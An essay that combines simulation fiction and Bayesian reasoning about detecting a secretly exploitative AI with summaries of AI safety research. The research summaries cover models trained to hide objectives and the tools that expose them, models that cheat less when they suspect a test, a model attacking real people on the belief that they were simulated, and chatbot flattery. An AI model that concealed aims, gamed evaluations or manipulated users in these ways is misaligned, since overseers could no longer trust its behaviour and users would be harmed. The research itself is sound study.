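In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), also published as *Counterfeit World*, a man works out from the inside that his world is a simulation. His exploiters are people, not AI. SF Encyclopedia's *Galouye, Daniel F* calls the novel in a sense a reworking of Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955). Both stories have an artificial world built for market research.

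The novel *Simulacron-3*, as described by the blogger Switchel Philosopher (2019), is set in 2034, when pollsters can stop anyone and the law requires an answer. About a quarter of all jobs are related to polling. A company has built a computer simulation of a city of 10,000 people so that it can study opinion without asking real citizens. The simulated people are conscious, and almost none of them know they are simulated. The simulation's inventor, Hannon Fuller, dies mysteriously, and Doug Hall takes over from him. Then the head of security, Morton Lynch, vanishes while Hall is with him.

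Hall has reason to doubt his own senses. According to Yoke's *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye* (2019), he has just returned from a rest after seizures brought on by overwork, and a friend and former teacher diagnoses paranoia. Someone also tries to kill him, but some people have ordinary motives. Pollsters could lose their jobs to the simulator, and his employer, who wants to use it to become president, has learned that Hall plans to expose him.

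Rainer Werner Fassbinder's television film of the novel, *World on a Wire* (1973), isolates its hero even further. He reports the disappearance to the police and the newspapers cover it, but then everyone tells him that they have never heard of the missing man (Reactor, *World on a Wire*, 2024). The published news stories disappear too (Celluloid Liberation Front, *World on a Wire*, 2010). To delete the man, the operators have to erase him from the newspapers and from other people's memories, but they miss the hero's memory.

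In the novel, Hall drives with a woman into unfamiliar countryside and brakes in terror. The paperback's teaser, which Jim F. remembered from childhood and posted to a mailing list, reads, "The road ended a hundred feet away!"

The next clue comes from Hall's own simulation. His company keeps a "contact unit" there, a simulated person who knows the world is a simulation and helps the programmers. One unit escapes into Hall's world by taking over an assistant's body. In the film, he tells the hero that this world is simulated too. Hall reasons that the operators of his world must also have a contact in it, and starts to look for that person.

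Finally Jinx, the woman he loves, admits that she comes from the world above. The operator there modelled Hall on himself and has since become a sadist. Celluloid Liberation Front quotes a passage in which he enjoys "watching imaginary entities go through simulated anguish". The people above have already killed Fuller, removed Lynch and started a riot against the company. When none of this works, they prepare to shut down Hall's world. Hall saves it but is fatally wounded. He wakes up in the operator's body because Jinx has switched the two men.

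Hall could recognise the signs partly because he ran a simulation himself, but he still needed someone from outside to tell him the truth and get him out. According to Reactor's review, the film's hero gains no power over his world by understanding it.

### Adding up the clues

Suppose someone starts with a 1% suspicion that an AI is secretly exploiting people. A peaceful year has a probability of 0.95 if the AI is exploiting them and 0.99 if it isn't, since a deceiver occasionally slips and even an honest AI occasionally has an accident. Then an anomaly appears that is 20 times more probable under deception. To update, the person writes the suspicion as odds, here 1 to 99, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio for each observation.

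| Evidence, starting from 1% | Calculation | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One peaceful year | 0.95 ÷ 0.99 = 0.96, so 0.96 to 99 | 0.96% |
| One anomaly | 1 × 20, so 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two independent anomalies | 1 × 20 × 20, so 400 to 99 | 80% |
| Two reports of the same anomaly from one source | 1 × 20 × 1, so 20 to 99 | 17% |

A peaceful year barely lowers the odds that an AI is hiding exploitation. Seventeen such years would halve those odds if each were independent evidence, but they aren't independent. An AI that has hidden something for ten years is probably good at hiding it, so the eleventh peaceful year is even weaker evidence than the first.

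The strengths of two clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. An investigator can check this by estimating how much more probable deception makes the second clue once the first has appeared. If Hall's illness made him imagine that Lynch vanished, it could easily make him imagine that the road ends too, so seeing the road end adds little evidence. A photograph of the place where it ends would add much more, because Hall's seizures can't affect a camera.

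Gladstone's evidence had the same problem, because Lamia and Severn both learned the Core's secrets from Ummon. Their agreement shows only that he told them the same story. The corpses Lee recovered and the Ousters' denial did not depend on Ummon, so they gave her stronger evidence than a third person who had talked to him would have.

### Planted evidence

The Core also planted evidence. According to Tropedia, the Core was behind even the attack on Bressia, so anyone who weighed the Ousters' record honestly would have reached the wrong conclusion.

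An exploiter could also plant false evidence against itself. Suppose a genuine anomaly turns up in 20% of years if the AI is exploiting people, while coincidence produces something similar in 1% of years if it isn't. If someone also stages convincing hoaxes in 9% of years in either case, the chance of seeing an anomaly becomes about 27% if the AI is exploiting people and 10% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to less than 3. One anomaly would then raise a 1% suspicion to only 2.7%. A few easily staged hoaxes can thus protect a guilty AI by making people tired of false alarms. In The Matrix Resurrections, the Analyst does something similar by letting Neo publish his memories as a game.

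A rival company or a hostile government could also forge a leak to make an innocent AI look guilty. Investigators should therefore give more weight to leaks containing claims they can check for themselves. A document describing a hidden cable is easy to forge, but if investigators dig at the location it gives and find one, the leaker's motives matter much less, although they would still need to find out who laid the cable.

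### If the concealment is perfect

Some physicists and philosophers have asked how people could tell if our universe were a simulation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of other civilisations, suggests looking for rounding errors in the laws of physics or shortcuts that save computing. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) considers errors in computers. Radiation from space sometimes flips a bit in a chip, more often on a mountain than in a mine. If the radiation were instead striking the simulators' hardware, the error rate would not depend on where our computers were.

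Careful simulators could correct such errors, and merely watching people might leave no trace. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) argues that simulators using an ordinary, classical computer could copy all the information in the simulation without affecting it. On a quantum computer, measuring the information would disturb it, so random spying would cause errors that precise experiments could detect. But the simulators could avoid this disturbance by reading only large-scale information. That would probably include people's thoughts, since there is no scientific evidence that the brain works as a quantum computer.

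*On testing the simulation theory* (2017) proposes forcing simulators into a visible mistake. Simulators need to keep their world consistent and avoid detection, and the paper's thought experiments with particles try to bring these two needs into conflict. The operators in *World on a Wire* face this conflict when they delete a man whom other people remember. Citizens could make such deletions harder to hide by keeping dated paper records in many places. That might work against the Core, which runs the Hegemony's networks, but the machines in *The Matrix* could change every page at once.

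Looking for evidence may be dangerous. In 2019 the philosopher Preston Greene warned in the *New York Times* that proof that we live in a simulation could lead its creators to end it, if their research depended on our ignorance. Switchel Philosopher notes the parallel with *Simulacron-3* but is "not losing any sleep over it". The danger depends on what the exploiter wants. Researchers might end a spoiled experiment, but machines that farm people for energy would lose their supply by killing everyone, so they would do better to discredit the discoverer. An exploiter would also benefit if fear stopped people from looking.

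If exploitation is perfectly concealed, no test from inside can reveal it. People then have only their original estimate of how probable exploitation is, and finding nothing gives them no reason to raise or lower it.

### When silence counts as proof

Some people treat a lack of evidence for a hidden threat as the strongest evidence for it. On 21 February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The government later imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes the story from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Saboteurs might have been waiting, but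 a winter without sabotage was still more likely if there were none.

Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general rule. Before a search, the average of the suspicions you might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable each result is, must equal the suspicion you hold now:

P(guilty) = P(guilty | sign) × P(sign) + P(guilty | no sign) × P(no sign)

If finding a sign would raise your suspicion, finding none must lower it, because your current suspicion should equal the average of your suspicion after each result, weighted by how likely that result is. Suppose a search would find a sign 30% of the time if the AI is guilty and 1% of the time if it is innocent. Starting from 1%, a sign raises suspicion to 23%, and no sign lowers it to 0.7%. The drop is small because the search was unlikely to find a sign. If the search could never find a sign, whether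 the AI was guilty or innocent, finding none would leave suspicion at exactly 1%, not raise it.

The absence of something can be suspicious when it would normally be present if nothing were wrong, as when a society has no visible refusers. But anyone who argues this way has to accept that finding a few contented refusers would be reassuring. Earl Warren's 1942 argument about Japanese Americans fails this test, because he treated the absence of sabotage as a sign that it was being planned, yet would hardly have been reassured by actual sabotage.

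The essay's other example comes from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century Jesuit who heard the confessions of many accused witches. If a woman fled when she heard that someone had denounced her, her flight counted as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, the devil was said to have kept her from leaving. Because Spee saw many cases, he noticed that the verdict was the same whatever the accused did. Investigators can avoid this by writing down beforehand which results would count for the AI and which against it.

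The physicist Don Page argues more fairly from the absence of evidence in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007). The cosmologist John Barrow had argued that people in a simulation should expect occasional glitches and slow drifts in the constants of nature. Page would expect even more chaos if the future equivalent of today's teenagers ran most simulations. Nobody has seen any of this, so he looks for reasons why we might not be simulated. The absence of glitches is evidence against careless simulators, but only weak evidence against careful ones.

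### Why the secret comes out in stories

Yudkowsky also warned against drawing conclusions about the real world from invented stories. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces his term for this mistake to a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that people who would never call *The Terminator* a prophecy still cite it as though it had happened somewhere. He also objects to calling *The Matrix* an example, because its events never happened.

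A story also draws attention to one possibility without giving any reason to single it out. Yudkowsky calls the idea that AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so it would take 24 independent anomalies of the kind above to make something that specific more likely than not. The broader idea that an AI secretly takes something from people is far less specific, so it should start with a higher probability, but the 1% used here is still a guess. Starting from one in a million, two independent anomalies would raise the probability to only 0.04%.

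Writers also choose plots that are exciting to follow. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. Exploitation that stayed perfectly hidden would also make a poor plot. If nobody ever discovered what the Core was doing, and the narrator never mentioned it, readers of *The Fall of Hyperion* would see only a prosperous civilisation linked by portals. The secret has to come out for the story to work, so Lee's message gets through, Ummon agrees to talk, and the operator's former lover takes Hall's side. Novelists would write mostly about secrets that come out even if only one in a hundred did in reality.

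Stories make exploitation look more common than it may be, because a deceptive AI creates more conflict than an honest one. They also make exploitation look easier to discover, which can lead to complacency. Someone who believes that people would have a 90% chance of exposing a deceptive AI within a century should lower a 1% suspicion of deception to about 0.1% after a hundred years without exposure. If the true chance is 5%, the suspicion should fall only to about 0.95%.

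## What examining a real AI system can show

The characters in these stories mostly judge the machines from outside. Researchers have much better access to a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot. They can search the text that developers trained it on, record its internal activity while it answers, and repeat a conversation with a copy that has no memory of the first one. They can also plant a secret in a model and see whether other people find it. By repeating this with many secrets, they can measure how often a detection method works, which nobody in the Hegemony could have done for a test of the Core.

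### Finding a planted secret

Marks and colleagues (2025) set up a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means earning high marks by exploiting faults in the marking, and they trained it to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its aim discovered it. This is encouraging, but the game tested only one hidden aim with four teams, and people cannot play again once they know the answer.

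*AuditBench* uses an AI investigator instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues made the models from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, giving each of 14 hidden behaviours to four versions. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached to the model, comes close to disguised management. A third is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

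The researchers trained half the secret behaviours into the models using sample conversations that showed the behaviour. For the other half, they adapted a method from Marks and colleagues, using 40,000 invented documents that described tests in which the model had behaved that way. At first the models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected the questions that had led to these disclosures and trained the models to answer them without revealing it. The stronger version of this training also used the disclosures as examples of what to avoid.

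The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with each system it investigated and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the secret |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text that the model had continued | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model had written in the user's place | 53.2% |
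| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words another AI had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus answers produced while a tool strengthened an internal pattern linked to honesty | 22.3% |

Asking a model to write the user's side of a conversation can reveal its secret because the model has learned to hide it only when answering as the assistant. When asked to do this, the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the secret in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the milder concealment training.

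Looking inside the models gave only limited help. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label. On one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the tools in the table that only sample the model's text reached 15. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder picked out patterns related to programming competitions, but the investigator couldn't work out what they meant. The honesty tool made the investigation harder, because models under its influence often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

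How the researchers had trained a model affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

How much an audit that finds nothing should reassure people therefore depends on how often it catches secrets. Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that a model has a secret, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit catches 22.2% of secrets, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 0.78%. If it catches 86.6%, the study's best result for one tool on one group of models, the chance falls to about 0.14%. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their models most resemble the advanced systems that will need auditing.

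The assumption about innocent models is also generous. All 56 models had a secret, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would "find" one where none existed. Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find, because this kind of narrow training leaves clear traces that a gradually developed aim might not. But a stronger investigator would probably make better use of the same tools.

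For half of the models, the 40,000 training documents describe the behaviour in plain English, so someone with access to them could have skipped most of this work. The investigator did not have access. A real developer has its own records, but an aim that nobody intended would not be labelled as such in them, and the records would be less trustworthy if the AI had helped to write or sort them.

### When the model recognises the test

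An audit is informative only if the model behaves during it much as it does elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, has become less confident that overseers will be able to catch misbehaviour. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties overseers rely on were weakening. The full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

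One danger is that a model may work out that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this by examining its models' internal activity during audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed, which matters more than the percentage because a model that recognised every test but behaved the same would be as easy to assess as one that recognised none.

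A small experiment measured such a change directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of AI behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Although Fable 5.1 cheated more, testing it would have given a more accurate picture of how it behaved when nobody mentioned a test.

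This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a more ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. But the method is good. An honest AI passes by behaving the same way in both conditions. A clever, deceptive AI could pass by treating every situation as a possible test, but then it could exploit people only when it was sure that no tester could have staged what it saw.

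Models also make the opposite mistake to people in the Matrix, by taking reality for a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 did this in July 2026 during an AISI test of its hacking skills, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often described its targets as simulated in its reasoning, on unsound grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

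### What happens in real conversations

Even a perfect audit of a model would not show how using it affects people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, used AI to classify the conversations so that they did not have to read private messages. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower its user: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

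Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development.

These figures describe a potential for harm. Doctors have a similar power over what patients believe and which treatments they get, and can use it to help or harm them. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people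 return to a chatbot to report a regret.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs that users had already made judgements or taken actions that were not really their own, and those users had often expressed regret. A thumbs up is therefore poor evidence that a conversation left the user better informed.

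Little of this fits the definition of disguised management. Most users asked for a verdict or a script, and Claude openly supplied one. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude flattered users by agreeing with what they already thought, and it seldom invented anything. Developers who train models to earn good ratings may reward this flattery without meaning to. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such replies much more or much less common, even though users appeared to prefer them.

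Among the rated conversations, the proportion with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot tell how much of the rise came from changes in Claude and how much from changes in who used it or left ratings. They also saw each conversation in isolation. The study has no baseline for what the same people would have believed or done if they had taken their troubles to a friend, who might have agreed just as readily. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it published unflattering results.

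### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Claude study, argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI plotted against them. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks cannot neglect them for long.

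AI could remove that need. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide, so even reluctant managers would hand over control. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that benefit from these changes can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their place in the economy through politics.

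In the milder version, people grow richer while their share of resources and decisions shrinks, and the prosperity hides the change. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside systems they neither understand nor influence. The result resembles the human farm in *The Matrix*, except that no equivalent of the Architect designed it.

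Tests designed to catch a plot would miss this process. Auditors could inspect the inner workings of every AI system in the economy and find no hidden aim, because each would be doing what its owner asked, and an insider would have no secret to leak. Nobody would stop people from leaving, though those who left might be poorer. In the milder version, even a comparison with the baseline could favour the AI if it measured only welfare. Investigators would have to measure influence, for example by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from people's work, or how often a law still takes effect when the largest AI-run companies oppose it.

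Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory's gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People in these scenarios slide towards disaster without organising or fighting back, which is not how societies have usually responded to new technology. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. That explains why resistance might fail, but not why the forecast should leave it out.

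A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, someone writing as a co-author of the paper replies to a related objection, that people could have loyal AI systems to represent them. The writer says loyal representatives might still fail to solve problems that need everyone to cooperate. If several states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, they might make peace or find more sophisticated ways to threaten one another, and the writer is unsure which is more likely.

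These objections weaken the severe version more than the milder one. Starving voters would know something was wrong and have strong reason to act, but voters who were getting richer might never make their declining influence an election issue.

People can hand work to machines without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It notes that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, but that they could also keep formal authority after losing any real influence. This suggests a practical check, similar to closing the farcasters for one day a month. A government could take back a task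 it had given to AI and see whether human staff could still do it for a few weeks. It could do this without first identifying a suspect, and the check would reveal a loss of control whether or not anyone had planned it.

### Personas that spread

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who posted messages online on behalf of AI characters that had emerged in their conversations. These "spiral personas" look more like parasites than either the Core or a chatbot that flatters its users. They typically claimed to be conscious, and some of the messages seemed meant for other chatbots or for the training data of future models.

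Such a persona could spread without planning anything. According to one reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, about a paragraph in a persona's style is enough to make another chatbot continue as the same character. If some personas happen to encourage their users to post such text, more copies of those personas will appear. People would then be working for something that might have no intentions.

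The essay is good evidence that this behaviour exists, because the posts are public, but much weaker evidence of how common or harmful it is. In replies to readers, Lopez reports recording 115 cases on Reddit, guesses that the total is between about 2,000 and tens of thousands, and admits to being poorly organised about collecting the data. Searching communities devoted to these personas finds the most committed users and misses anyone who kept quiet or lost interest. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes a search of hundreds or thousands of Reddit accounts, which has the same weakness.

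Readers also disputed the word "parasitic". One suggested that people who believe they are helping a conscious being are practising misguided altruism. Another thought that the chatbot only reflects and amplifies its user's ideas. Lopez replies to the first objection that users' motives and consent do not settle whether a persona is a parasite, just as an infected ant's feelings would not. That is reasonable, but Lopez's definition also requires harm to the user, which is hard to judge from someone's posts. Lopez could not honestly say that most cases were harmless, and hoped to do more rigorous research.

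The Claude study gives the essay some independent support. In a random sample of conversations, it found some in which Claude confirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings. But it had no category for personas that recruit people to spread them, so it can't show how common such personas are.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, discusses what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction would be that personas which ask users to post on their behalf become more common over time, even if users like them no better than other personas. Researchers with access to a chatbot's traffic could check this by counting such requests in a random sample of conversations each month.

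## Whether contented people can still be exploited

In the Claude study, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that had left them believing something false. An AI that secretly used people might likewise be able to show that they were satisfied. Suppose investigators prove that the AI takes something from people who live long, pleasant lives and have no complaints. Philosophers disagree about whether it has wronged anyone, and about what the wrong would be.

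### Cypher's steak

In *The Matrix*, Cypher, a member of Morpheus's crew, has spent nine years outside the simulation, eating gruel on a cold ship and hiding from the machines. He secretly meets an Agent in a restaurant inside the Matrix and agrees to betray Morpheus. In return, the machines will put him back in a pod and give him the life of someone rich and important, with no memory of having left. He knows that the steak he is eating doesn't exist, but he enjoys it anyway and concludes that "ignorance is bliss."

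Cypher's wish is hard to judge fairly because he later murders several of his crewmates. But he could have wanted to go back without betraying anyone, and hedonism, a respectable theory of well-being, supports that wish. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. On this view, a simulated steak that tastes as good as a real one is just as good for the person eating it. Hedonists can challenge their critics to find a moment when something goes wrong for a contented captive. They could still condemn the machines for killing people, or for being likely to turn cruel later, but they would say that taking energy nobody misses has no victim.

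Cypher differs from the other captives because he has lived both inside and outside the simulation and knowingly agrees to be farmed. But his consent is flawed because he cannot change his mind once the machines have erased his memory.

### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which he asks whether you would plug in for life. You would forget having done so, and everyone else could have a machine too.

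Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into a machine that would give them any experience they wanted. *Experience machine*, a page of reading notes, lists his reasons: we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we want contact with a deeper reality.

In the 1989 version of the experience machine thought experiment, friendly and trustworthy aliens provide the machines, so the only remaining objection is that users lose touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against using *The Matrix* to understand the experiment, because people who think of the film may be reacting to its slavery. Anything wrong with the aliens' offer would also be wrong with the Matrix, where the machines also take something from people and control them.

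Hegemony citizens in the Hyperion novels live in the real world, so Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, which the encyclopedia also describes, is a closer comparison for them. One man is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has identical experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Hedonists have to say that both lives are equally good for the men living them, which most people find hard to believe.

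The hedonists Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral judgements interfere with comparisons of this kind. We might think less of the deceived man's life because his family is behaving badly, not because his life is going badly. This is a reasonable defence of hedonism, but it does not excuse exploitation, because it accepts that the deceivers are behaving badly.

### Asking people who are already inside

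Surveys support Nozick's guess. When Dan Weijers asked 79 people about the original machine, 84% refused to plug in. But they may have refused because they were attached to the life they already had, whether or not it was real. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking people to imagine they were already in a machine and whether they would unplug.

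The Chronicle of Higher Education retells a version of the thought experiment in which a man comes to your door and says you have spent your whole life plugged into an experience machine. *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes his apology that the operators meant to connect someone else. You can leave the machine, or stay and have them erase your memory of the conversation.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% of student participants chose to stay in the machine when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told that they were really a millionaire in Monaco. Students given no details of the life outside were almost evenly divided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the share who chose reality, but that figure applies only to the prison version.

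Weijers and Rowland then asked about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and must now choose one for good.

| Survey | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine from real life | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
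| Weijers | Boris, who was much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 10% |

De Brigard explains the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. If the students in the Monaco version were similar to the people Weijers asked about Nozick's machine, at least 34% of people (50 minus 16) would choose the machine if they were already in it and reality if they were not. This is only a rough estimate, because the two surveys used different stories and De Brigard's sample was small. Staying can also be rational, since people who left would lose everyone they had ever known.

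De Brigard returned to the argument in a 2025 chapter whose title, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, is too strong. About half of the students chose to leave the machine even when they knew nothing about the life outside. In Rowland's survey, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris when he would be equally happy either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, though, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much, because they did not have to give up any of Boris's happiness for it.

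An exploiter could take advantage of this bias by putting people in the machine first and asking for their consent afterwards. Leaving them in the real world might work even better. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept the machine, but 53% would accept a pill that made them happier without changing what they perceive. The TechnoCore's bargain with the Hegemony is more like the pill, because it leaves people in the real world.

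### Whether their beliefs are false

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that anyone who has always lived in a simulation of a whole world is surrounded by real things. By contrast, people who refuse Nozick's machine usually assume that nothing inside it is real.

If physicists discovered that computation underlies the behaviour of particles, we would conclude that tables are made of bits, not that tables don't exist. Chalmers argues that saying we live in a simulation amounts to saying that computation underlies physics, that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and that our minds lie outside it but interact with it. Many religious people already believe something like the last two claims without doubting that tables and chairs exist.

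Chalmers says Neo is right when he thinks he has hair, even though his body in the pod is bald. Neo learned the word "hair" inside the Matrix, so he uses it to mean virtual hair, which he has. If the machines connected someone only yesterday and she now thinks she is in Las Vegas, she is wrong, because she learned the name in the outside world and means the city there.

Chalmers makes some exceptions to his main argument, and they matter more here than the argument itself. If the creators interfere with the simulation, its inhabitants may have much less control over events than they think. If the simulation started recently, they are wrong about the distant past. He also thinks we would find it worse to be in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who grows up in an artificial town full of actors, than in a simulation. Truman is right about the tables in front of him but wrong about almost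 everything further away.

The Hegemony resembles Truman's town in that its citizens are right about everyday things, such as their furniture, but wrong about what happens to their brains when they use a farcaster. Chalmers has since defended the view that life in a simulation can be "perfectly meaningful", as Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* puts it. This view is plausible, but it doesn't excuse running a simulation in order to use the people in it.

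### Whose plan they are living out

Pryor's *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix* starts with a test of whether people care about things they will never experience. You are offered ten dollars to let your friends ridicule you behind your back. A hypnotist will make you forget the arrangement, and your friends keep secrets so well that you will never find out. At least 95% of Pryor's students turn the money down. Ten dollars is not much, so the test doesn't show how strongly they care. Pryor also accepts that plugging into the Matrix could be reasonable if the real world were miserable enough.

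Pryor then argues that people who have spent their whole lives in the Matrix, the "contented slaves", lack something they value, which is control over their future. The machines keep the simulation at the end of the twentieth century, so they presumably have to reset it from time to time. A captive can open a restaurant or become a famous actor, but can't bring about lasting social change, because the next reset would wipe it out. The machines would also probably sabotage anyone trying to build an AI. The captives also have false beliefs about fundamental physics, but few people other than physicists would be very upset by that. Their friends and lovers are mostly real people in other pods.

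The energy farming bothers Pryor much less. The machines may be taking only energy that nobody was using, and people may live longer, healthier lives in the pods than in the wild.

This explains well what is wrong with disguised management. It fits Philip Pettit's idea of domination, and it doesn't depend on whether the steak is real. But it gives little reason to object to disguised extraction that doesn't affect people's choices. If an AI used people's brains while they slept and never influenced what they did, they would still be in charge of their civilisation. To explain what is wrong with that, we need a theory of exploitation.

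### Deals that benefit both sides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. This doesn't always leave them worse off. In the encyclopedia's example, someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. She buys it and lives, so both sides gain. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that deals like this can still be exploitative. The hiker is better off than with no deal, but worse off than with a fair one.

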